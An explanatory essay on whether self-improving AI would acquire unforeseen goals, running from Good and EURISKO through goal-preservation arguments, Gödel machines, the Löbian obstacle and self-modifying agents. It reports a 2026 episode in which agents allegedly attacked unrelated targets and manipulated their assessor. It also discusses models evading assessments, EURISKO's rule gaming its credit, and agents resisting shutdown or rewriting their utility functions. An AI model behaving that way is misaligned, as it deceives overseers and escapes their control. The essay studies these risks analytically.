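# Whether self-improving AI would develop unforeseen goals, and what cultural evolution can and cannot tell us about it

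## The question and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and each version is better than the last at making the next improvement. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether this would happen and how fast it would go. A smaller dispute is about whether such a system would, after many rounds, pick up goals that nobody gave it, and whether those goals would take resources away from further improvement. People in this dispute often point to human history. As culture made people far more capable, they also came to want many things that have little to do with surviving and having children.

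In a hypothetical case, a laboratory gives an AI system a large cluster of chips for two months and instructs it only to become better at machine-learning research. The system rewrites parts of its own training code, trains trial versions of itself, tests them on a set of research problems and keeps the changes that raise the score. This goes well for some weeks. Then an engineer reading the usage logs finds that the system is using 15% of the computing time to build an archive of its old experiments, which nobody asked for. It sorts and relabels the experiments, and reruns some from the first week to fill in missing entries.

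Whether something like this is likely and whether it would slow the improvement down are separate questions. The archive may waste 15% of the cluster for two months, or the system may find a pattern in it that makes the next version much better.

### Good's argument

The idea that a self-improving machine would run away from human abilities is usually traced to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it. Spelled out, they make five steps:

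1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and would design better ones again.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth of capability that leaves human intelligence far behind.

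Step 4 is implicit in the original, which goes straight from what the machine could design to the explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. The argument needs this step to get from what the machine *could* do, in step 3, to what it *would* do. A machine able to design its successor might work on something else, so step 4 depends on the assumption that the machine keeps working on improvement.

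Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, pictured people using a good enough machine to design a better one, and thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that what mattered was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1965) opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later literature on self-improvement and goals is about whether a machine would keep the aim it was given after redesigning itself repeatedly, which is a separate problem from giving it the aim.

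The argument also assumes that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. This does no harm in step 1, because a machine that beats everybody at everything comes out ahead however one adds up the results. It is a problem in steps 4 and 5, because version five may be better than version four at proving theorems and worse at planning experiments. Which machine is better then depends on how much weight one gives to each ability. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise for the missing step, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of the field's terms, includes the thesis in a quotation from Chalmers. Increases can be proportionate only if they can be measured, and without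 some scale nobody can say whether a system that rewrites itself is improving or only changing.

A further gap, which economists have studied, is that each improvement may be harder to make than the one before, even for a machine that never turned aside and was measured on a perfect scale. In a 2026 paper that Cunningham excerpts, Tom Davidson and three co-authors make explosive growth depend on whether the feedback from technology and the wider economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 1.1 further improvements of the same size, so that the process grows. If the archive takes 15% of the resources and results fall in proportion, the figure drops to about 0.94 and the process peters out. If the figure had started at 2, it would drop to 1.7 and growth would continue. How much a stray goal matters therefore depends partly on how strongly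 the improvement was already compounding.

### Degrees of self-improvement

Self-improvement, in the broad sense, means a system changing its own code, weights, instructions or tools, or building its successor, to perform better. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. This definition covers very different arrangements, and a fair amount of the public disagreement in 2026 is between people who have different ones in mind.

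At the low end, people use AI tools to build AI. For example, an engineer asks this year's model to write some of the code that will train next year's. Strictly speaking, the people are doing the improving, and the computer scientist John Thickstun says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have worked this way for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the practice as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use inside a process that people run.

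At a higher level of self-improvement, an agent rewrites its own instructions or code. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. An agent that keeps failing because it edits the wrong file might add a line to its instructions to check the file name first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists systems that revise their outputs, systems that adapt their own harness while in use, and systems that train on data they have generated. The harness is the program around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. These systems differ in how much of the change lasts. Revising an output leaves the system as it was, while editing the harness changes how the system handles later tasks, and training on its own data changes the model's weights.

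At the highest level, an AI designs its successor without a person making any of the choices. The AI decides what the next model should learn and how, runs the training, and judges the result.

Companies and writers disagree about which of these to call "recursive self-improvement". According to CityNews, some leading companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use it for the fully autonomous kind. Yet in another text of June 2026, quoted by Cunningham, Clark separates a "maximalist" version, where an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, where the laboratories' productivity compounds. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly distinguishes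 "weak" from "strong" recursion. Weak recursion means roughly that a technology is a key input to its own improvement. The essay also argues that the debate has become badly oversimplified.

The word "recursive" refers to compounding improvement, but much of the fear is about autonomy, and either can occur without the other. Improvement compounds if each model speeds up work on the next, even when people make every decision in the laboratory. An AI might also build a successor without help, and that successor might be no better at building. Autonomy probably matters more for the question of goals, because an engineer who reviews each change can find the archive and delete it.

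In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. An agent that edits its instructions keeps the same weights and whatever training put into them. A successor may start from fresh weights and inherit only data, code and some design decisions. Calling both "self-improvement" treats a line of systems as one system, although a goal's chances of surviving differ between the two cases.

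By late 2026 AI did much of the work of building AI, but Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice its earlier rate, with people still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models could not yet build their successors without people but might become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic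 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### Goals, drift and diversion

A system has a goal if it adjusts its behaviour to changing circumstances so as to bring about the same result. A thermostat meets this definition in a very minimal sense. The system doesn't need to have feelings or know what it is doing. The examples below come from the laboratory with the archive.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
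|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a system performs over a stated range of tasks | It solves 62 of 100 research problems in March and 70 in April |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one wants | The score on those 100 problems, in place of skill at research |
| Final goal | Something a system pursues for its own sake | Better research, if the instruction took hold as the laboratory meant it |
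| Instrumental goal | Something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal | Freeing up memory so that larger experiments will fit |
| Unforeseen goal | A goal, final or instrumental, that the designers neither gave the system nor predicted | Completing the archive |
| Goal drift | Gradual change in what a system pursues, over a long task or over rounds of self-improvement | In week one it looks for better methods; by week eight it looks for anything that lifts the score |
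| Goal preservation | A system's tendency to keep its present final goals when it changes itself | It turns down a faster version of its code because that version would stop checking whether results are true |
| Diversion | The share of a system's resources spent on something other than raising its own capability | The 15%, if the archive does nothing for research |

The "if" in the last row matters because a usage log shows where the computing time went but not whether it produced a benefit, so nobody can measure diversion from the log alone. Diversion also doesn't imply a stray goal. A model that spends 90% of its computing time answering customers' questions has a diversion of 90%, even if its owners planned for it to do so.

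### Three things people call "a new goal"

The engineer's report that the system has developed a new goal could mean any of three things, and each would need different evidence to support it.

Keeping the archive in order may be a new instrumental goal, in which case the system still pursues better research and the archive is a means to it. We could test this by making the archive useless, for instance by giving the system a search tool that finds any old experiment at once. If the system then stops sorting and relabelling, the archive was a means. We can also predict some instrumental goals before anyone has built the system, because some means, such as more computing power, help with almost any long project. Much of the case for expecting new instrumental goals therefore rests on argument rather than observation.

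The system may be filling in the archive because a round of self-modification changed its final goal, and it now does this work for its own sake. In that case, it would continue after the search tool arrived, while the version from before the change would not do the work in the same situation. Showing this requires running the same test on saved copies from successive rounds, since studying a single version, however carefully, isn't enough.

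Or it may be a flaw from the original training that only now shows. Perhaps the people who graded the system's early work gave slightly higher marks to tidy records, and training left the system with a tendency towards tidy records, which it never had the computing time to act on. The work would again carry on after the search tool arrived, but this time the old copy, given the big cluster, would start an archive too. The evidence for this explanation would come from the training data and from rerunning old versions under new conditions. In this case, self-improvement has only exposed an existing flaw.

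Real cases will be less clear-cut. If the system trains its next version on records of its own work, the next version may keep a habit even when it no longer serves its original purpose, and an instrumental goal will have become a final one. The tests also assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes, in a summary of Amodei's proposals, that powerful models may evade assessments.

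The same article recounts a 2026 episode in which a group of OpenAI's agents allegedly went beyond their assigned tasks, launched cyber activities against unrelated targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to manipulate the system assessing their performance. The episode bears only indirectly on self-improvement, because the agents were taking a test, not rebuilding themselves. Still, it shows how hard it is to tell which kind of goal lies behind a behavior. Interfering with the assessor could equally have been a means to a high score or the product of training that had rewarded scores over honest work all along. Nor can the episode establish that a final goal changed, because that would require comparing versions of the agents.

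The distinction matters a great deal for the claim that self-improvement *produces* new goals, though it may seem academic to the engineer with 15% of the cluster missing, since all three are unforeseen and use up chips. A changed final goal would support the claim directly. A new instrumental goal supports it if the system adopted that goal only once it had become capable enough to pursue it. An old training flaw hardly supports it at all, and the remedy would be better training at the start.

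### Why human culture comes into it

No AI system has yet gone through many rounds of redesigning itself without people, so those who want a precedent mostly look to cultural evolution. The term means change in a population's beliefs, skills and aims as these vary, pass from person to person by learning, and spread unequally. Its most striking product is cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone, such as how to smelt iron. The comparison is attractive because cultural evolution is the only known case in which general capability grew far faster than genes could have changed, and people's aims changed along with it. Natural selection had favoured whatever left descendants, yet people with culture took vows of celibacy, limited their families and devoted their lives to mathematics. As with the archive, it is unclear whether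 their final goals changed or the same drives merely led to new behaviour. Aims that competed with reproduction could also still add to capability, as when a monk who left no children copied manuscripts that later generations could learn from.

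## The first self-improving programs, 1950 to 1983

Attempts to build a program that improves itself are nearly as old as electronic computing. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, provided they threw nothing away. As a shortcut, he proposed writing a "child machine", a program that imitates a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped the child's mind would need very little mechanism. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) estimates that the teaching would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult directly. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They listed self-improvement as one of seven aspects of the problem and thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it.

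Neither text explained how to do it. In Hall's judgement, the programs that came closest were AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s.

### AM and its agenda

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes a program of the same name that looked for interesting mathematics. The program started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with about 25 blanks for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and "worth". An agenda listed possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons for doing each. AM took the task with the best reasons, carried it out with whatever heuristics applied, and returned to the agenda. A task could create a new concept, which brought new blanks to fill, so the program never ran out of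 tasks.

One of AM's heuristics was to look at the inputs that give a function's extreme results, when those results can be put in order. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes. Starting from sets, AM reached counting numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It proved nothing, and on its own it found no mathematics new to mathematicians.

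AM added to its concepts, but its heuristics stayed as Lenat had written them. After a while they suited the new concepts badly.

### Heuristics that work on heuristics

EURISKO, AM's successor, stored each heuristic as a record with named slots, the same form it used for everything else, from prime numbers to laser guns. A heuristic that could modify concepts could therefore also modify heuristics. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the cycle behind the program. EURISKO gathers data about new concepts, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses and makes definitions that let it state the useful hypotheses briefly. From time to time it turns hindsight into a new heuristic, and more rarely it changes the form in which it stores knowledge. Lenat added these last two steps after seeing what AM did without them.

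*EURISKO*, Lenat's companion paper of the same year, describes how the program worked. The program ran three nested loops, which chose a topic, a task from that topic's agenda, and a heuristic to apply to the task. After each task it recorded how long the work had taken and which rules had succeeded. Records had a worth between 0 and 1000, and a heuristic's worth reflected how useful it had been to the program. The worth of one weapon in a war game fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time drawing analogies from it and got little out of them. When several heuristics fitted a task, the program preferred those with higher worth, other things being equal.

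Lenat describes one case of a heuristic editing another. A rule labelled H12 had succeeded many times, and a second rule was to generalise anything with such a record. EURISKO therefore copied H12 and, in the copy, replaced an AND with an OR in the quick test for whether the rule might apply. The copy passed this test much more often than the original but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it, then wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave these rules only some chance of being followed, recorded how they did, and eventually kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of another.

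This is self-improvement in the sense used here, though within limits. Lenat also stored the program's main loop as an editable record so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but every attempt ended in bugs.

EURISKO's best-known result came from a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Many of its ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat had reviewed the program's work about every twelve hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He attributed the win 60%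 to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

### The rule that signed other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and examined it, but could not at first see what made it so good. They then watched it run and saw that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

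The harm such a rule does depends on how the program converts credit into computing time. Suppose a simpler program has ten rules, each with a worth of 500, and divides 100 hours of computing among them each round in proportion to worth. Nine of the rules each make one good discovery for every ten hours they run. A discovery earns 10 points for every rule on its list of discoverers, and each useful rule loses about as much on failed attempts, so it stays near 500. The tenth rule discovers nothing but adds its name to every discovery. It gains 90 points in the first round and reaches the ceiling on worth in the sixth.

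| Situation | Hours for the nine useful rules | Hours for credit-taking rules |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rules at 500 | 90 | 10 |
| The credit-taker reaches 999 | 82 | 18 |
| Four variants of it also reach 999 | 47 | 53 |
| The useful rules then sink to 400 | 42 | 58 |

A single credit-taker does limited damage because a rule's worth has a ceiling. The third row is the dangerous one, and it is plausible because EURISKO made variants of successful rules, as it did with H12. In the fourth row, the useful rules have less time to make discoveries, so they earn less credit and then get even less time. If worth fades without fresh credit, the credit-takers can't take over completely, because they depend on other rules to make the discoveries they take credit for.

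EURISKO's own calculations were more complicated, because it ranked tasks by their reasons and treated worth as only one consideration in choosing rules. A rule that only writes its name also takes very little time to run. Lenat does not quantify the harm H59 did, and the main harm may have been that the program's highest-rated heuristic was useless as a guide to what worked.

### A goal, or a flaw in the bookkeeping

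H59 did not itself have a goal, even in the sense that a thermostat does. If Lenat had moved the list of discoverers to another slot, the rule would have kept writing its name in the old one. Considered alone, it exploited a careless proxy, since the program treated a name on a list as evidence of a contribution. On this reading, the remedy is to record contributions more accurately, and we can learn little from the episode about whether self-improving systems acquire goals.

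EURISKO as a whole is a harder case, because it kept producing new rules and favouring those with high worth. If Lenat had moved the list, the program might eventually have produced a rule that wrote in the new place, and the system would then have had a goal in that sense. Deleting H59 would not have removed that tendency. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he put there. He finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

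If this second reading is right, a system that rewrites itself needs at least one part that it cannot rewrite, and people have to get that part right themselves. Even if they do, that part only prevents tampering. A rule could still earn credit without tampering, for discoveries that score well but are useless. The same problem returned in the 2020s with agents that exploit their scoring.

The second reading explains more of what Lenat had to do, but it doesn't make the goal new. He had built EURISKO to favour rules with high worth from the start, and self-modification provided a way to satisfy that goal that he had not foreseen. The crew of 101 came out of the same kind of search, but Lenat was happy with that result because he wanted to win the tournament and did not mind how. H59 is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement produces new final goals, and fairly good evidence that it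 finds unwelcome ways of satisfying old ones.

Nothing in EURISKO protected its aims. During an experiment that Lenat calls ill-advised, the program produced a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was one of the first EURISKO then deleted, which ended the problem.

### Why the programs ran out of steam

At first Lenat blamed AM's decline on its inability to make new heuristics, and expected to solve the problem by applying the same methods to heuristics. For years the results were terrible. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute both AM's success and this failure to representation, the form in which a program stores knowledge.

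AM wrote its concepts as short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics. A one-word change could turn a test for "a set whose members are all sets" into a test for "a list whose members are all lists", which is also a sensible idea. In Lenat's account, AM was exploring small Lisp programs, a large share of which happened to be decent mathematics. Once its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes mostly produced junk. Changes to heuristics worked even less well from the start, since many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long. Breaking them up into many specialised slots shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the same crude changes began to yield good heuristics.

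In 1983 Lenat thought EURISKO was working, though his results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and classed 200 of them as interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had left little to find in these fields, or that he had organised the material too rigidly.

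Ken Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) gives a second explanation, which he reached after partly rebuilding both programs at MIT. He argues that a discovery program stops unless it can build on its own discoveries. AM could not build on its step from sets to numbers. The heuristic responsible for that step, CANONIZE, detected that lists can be the same size without being equal, and replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that lists of equal size became identical. Lenat named the resulting rows of tokens "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few predefined kinds of grouping, and the rows of tokens had no structure for it to work on, so AM used it only once.

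Haase's condition is close to what makes self-improvement recursive. His explanation is compatible with Lenat's, and nobody ran the experiments that would show how much each factor contributed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because, although it behaved in new and interesting ways, no follow-up studies established why it succeeded or failed.

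### The bootstrap fallacy

After several decades of programs that learned for a while and then stalled, many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that this is true of many machines but asks whether it is true of all possible ones. He distinguishes unlimited improvement from two easier achievements, matching human intelligence and exceeding human speed. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and it might build another, without any of them being able to improve without limit. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person might still reach the same limit, only sooner.

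The claim is about *unlimited* improvement, so even if true, it would not settle the dispute about goals. H59 was among the first heuristics EURISKO made, long before any limit on its improvement mattered.

One of Hall's three arguments for the claim is that no known intelligence improves itself without limit, so those who believe in such a thing have to show how it could work. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees learn a good deal, but each species has a ceiling, and no chimpanzee will ever build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People also learn in set phases and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. It is reasonable to place the burden of proof on believers, but the argument proves nothing about minds that nobody has yet seen. Hall points out that one could have argued in the same way that machines cannot reproduce because no factory does, even though living cells do.

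The argument from experience rests on the record of AI. Programs that learned from experience did so only within an area their designers had marked out, and general programs "learned" when somebody programmed them. Automatic programming, the obvious route to self-improvement, had largely disappeared as a field by the time Hall wrote. Of the three arguments, this one has held up worst, because by late 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI. Hall had already replied in 2007 that evolution also searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.

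The argument from inductive bias is the most theoretical. Any learner needs a bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others, because countless explanations fit the same data. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, so if the bias stays fixed, a learner quick enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn. Hall answers that a community can try out many biases even when each member is stuck with one, and he concludes from the example of the scientific community that unlimited learning is possible. EURISKO could also change its bias, though slowly. It gained about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it discovered, and each new kind changed which heuristics were easy to find.

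## The argument that a self-improving AI would keep its goals, 2003 to 2020

EURISKO edited itself and then checked whether the edit had helped, but it could not predict how an edit would affect its goals. In the 2000s several theorists asked how a system that could predict this would behave, and they concluded that it would keep its original goals. If they were right, self-improvement may give a system any number of new instrumental goals without changing its final goals.

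The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a system would still do what its designers intended after many generations of self-improvement. The following year Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design, by which he meant tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. Protecting its own goals was one of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, needed two sentences for the reasoning. With its assumptions written out, it runs:

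1. The system has final goals that concern the future.
2. It can predict, at least roughly, how a change to itself would alter what it does later.
3. It judges every option, including changes to itself, by the final goals it has now.
4. A later version with different final goals would usually do less for the present ones.
5. So the system rejects changes to its final goals, unless a change brings some benefit that makes up for the loss.

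Economists would describe this as a comparison of expected utilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If the system's present function is U and a proposed replacement is V, the system compares the U it expects from keeping U with the U it expects from switching to V. V affects the comparison only by changing what the system would do after the switch.

Suppose a system values only proving new theorems and expects to prove 1,000 next year. An engineer offers an edit that would make it value fine typesetting instead, after which it would prove about 50. That year might score 10,000 by the new goal, but the system judges the edit by its current goal, so it compares 1,000 theorems with 50 and declines. If the edit came with hardware thirty times as fast, the system would expect to prove 1,500 theorems after the edit, and it would accept.

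The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns, and Omohundro thought that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources to serve its goal of playing chess. If the argument is right, a self-improving AI would develop unforeseen instrumental goals but keep its final goals. The laboratory's mysterious archive would then be either a means to better research or the result of an old flaw from training.

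The argument also applies to an AI's successors. Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy. It can let its current code be replaced, as long as the replacement has the same goals.

### A machine that demands proof

Five years before Omohundro's paper on drives, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that makes this comparison by formal proof, which he described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program has two parts, which share the computer's time. One works on the task and can use any existing learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proof search starts from axioms, which are statements taken as given. They describe the hardware, the computing resources each operation uses, what the designers know about the environment, the program's initial code, and its utility function. A typical utility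 function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so a successful proof also establishes that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The machine can compare the two utilities without calculating either exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine would save more time than the rewrite takes.

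Schmidhuber's machine would never have made EURISKO's swap of AND for OR, because true axioms cannot yield a proof that a harmful edit helps. The machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one, a rule that implements premise 3.

Schmidhuber's machine can keep its goal and still stop improving. He mentions environments where the greatest reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible forever. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to save time. Good's argument assumes that a machine able to design its successor will do so, and that assumption would fail here even though the machine's goal had not changed.

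Requiring proof also limits which improvements the machine can make. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove and, because its lifetime is limited, those it can't prove soon enough. Nobody knows how to write down the axioms for a large neural network working in an office. The laboratory's system in the earlier example keeps any edit that raises its score. A higher score is much weaker evidence than a proof, so some of the edits it keeps may have changed its goals.

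### Losing a goal one upgrade at a time

Suppose each upgrade doubles an agent's capability but has a 10% chance of destroying its original goal. The agent achieves its goal in proportion to its capability, and if the goal is destroyed, it achieves nothing by its original standard. It accepts the first upgrade because it can expect to achieve 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as it would without it. It accepts the next upgrade for the same reason.

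| Upgrades | Capability | Chance that the goal survives | Expected achievement of the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.59 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.35 | 357 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.12 | about 127,000 |

At every step, the agent does what best serves its original goal in expectation, so it makes no mistake by its own standard. But after ten steps it has probably lost that goal, and if the offers never ended, it would almost certainly lose it. An agent can therefore want to keep its goal, in the sense used in the argument above, and still be unlikely to keep it.

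In general, the agent accepts an upgrade when the risk is below 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which the upgrade multiplies capability. If the upgrade doubles capability, the agent accepts any risk under 50%. If it adds 10%, the limit is about 9%, so the agent would turn down a 10% risk. Large improvements are therefore more dangerous to the agent's goals than small ones, because the agent will accept more risk to get them. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI would decline to improve itself for fear of losing its goals. In this model, the agent declines only when the risk is above the limit.

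The result depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. If the agent has a goal it can more or less finish, worth at most 100 on this scale, it accepts seven upgrades and then stops, with a 48% chance of having kept the goal. The agent will be more cautious if losing the goal means a successor that works against the goal rather than ignoring it. It may also be able to reduce the risk by checking carefully. If checking cuts the risk to 1%, the goal has a 90% chance of surviving ten upgrades, and the agent would give up as much as 9% of what it expects to achieve in return for the checking. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to deliberate in this way and to study themselves closely before changing anything.

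Checking has to happen before each upgrade, because a system that loses its goal in one upgrade has no reason to restore it in the next. It will judge later changes by its new goal and protect that one.

The 10% figure is invented. Researchers began to measure goal drift in AI agents only in the 2020s, but theorists had already found reasons why the risk could not be zero, even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

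### Trusting a successor's proofs

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem in logic that they called the Löbian obstacle. It arises when an agent that acts only on what it can prove from its axioms wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's proofs one at a time, because the successor is meant to find proofs the agent could not. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor has the same axioms, the agent must prove from those axioms that everything provable from them is true.

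A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent agent cannot prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. For any statement S, if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then they also prove S. An agent that had this guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "1 = 2" and "this plan is safe" for any plan. A consistent agent can give the guarantee only to a successor with weaker axioms. That successor can give it only to one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

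Schmidhuber claimed that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all later rewrites that the rewrite affects. Löb's theorem makes such a proof hard to find when the later rewrites depend on proofs that nobody has seen yet.

The best reply is to stop requiring certainty. Mathematicians rely on each other's results without a proof that their colleagues are always right, and Schmidhuber notes that a machine which attaches probabilities to its statements avoids some of the difficulties with consistency. I think this reply succeeds for any system that people are likely to build, since none of them will rely on proof alone. But an agent that trusts its successor on good evidence accepts some chance of error in each generation, so the table above still applies to it.

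### Goals that refer to an outdated picture of the world

An agent's utility function refers to objects and states in its model of the world. In 2011 Peter de Blanc pointed out that if the agent replaces that model, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. He called this an ontological crisis.

For example, people might instruct a system to keep all forty bird species in a nature reserve alive. Its model sorts birds into species by their looks. Later it builds a better model from genetic data, in which two kinds of bird that look identical are separate species, and two that look different are a single species in two colours. "Species" in the old goal might now mean groups that look alike or separate lineages. Both readings fit everything the system did before, but only the second would require it to save a marsh that is home to just one of the two identical-looking species.

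The system can't choose between the two readings by comparing expected utilities, because its present utility function assigns numbers only to states of the old model. Wanting to keep its goal therefore isn't enough to determine which reading would count as keeping it.

De Blanc discussed ways of matching old states to new ones, and Bostrom, in a footnote, treats the problem as rewriting the old goal in a new notation. That is probably right for most changes of model, since most of the old cases carry over, and what counted as a bird still does. It is less reassuring for self-improvement, because better models of the world are one of the main things a self-improving system would gain, and two translations of a goal tend to differ in cases the designers never considered.

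### Three agents and a bug in a chess program

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what an agent must be like for the goal-preservation argument to hold. Their model agents could modify themselves without limit. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function, or the policy (the rule by which it picks actions), that it will have at the next step.

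One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose good play brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, careless play brings 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 10 in total. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

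| Agent | How it values the future | Value if it leaves its goal alone | Value if it types the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its present policy continues | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting correctly how its changed self would act | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. It may then care only about being able to keep enjoying its perfect scores, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident, because it doesn't recognize that the command would affect its later play. Only the realistic agent refuses, because a version of itself that gave every move a score of 1 would play badly.

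Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will only ever adopt policies that are also optimal by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and let the agent break ties in any way. Their result is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy is harmless.

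Omohundro's argument assumes that any sufficiently intelligent system can predict the effects of changing itself and will judge them by its present goals. The ignorant agent fails because it can't predict those effects, and the hedonistic agent fails because it doesn't judge them by its present goals. After this paper, both abilities look more like design requirements that designers could miss. Everitt and colleagues note that many AI systems are built around reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and they see a risk that such systems could be hedonistic agents.

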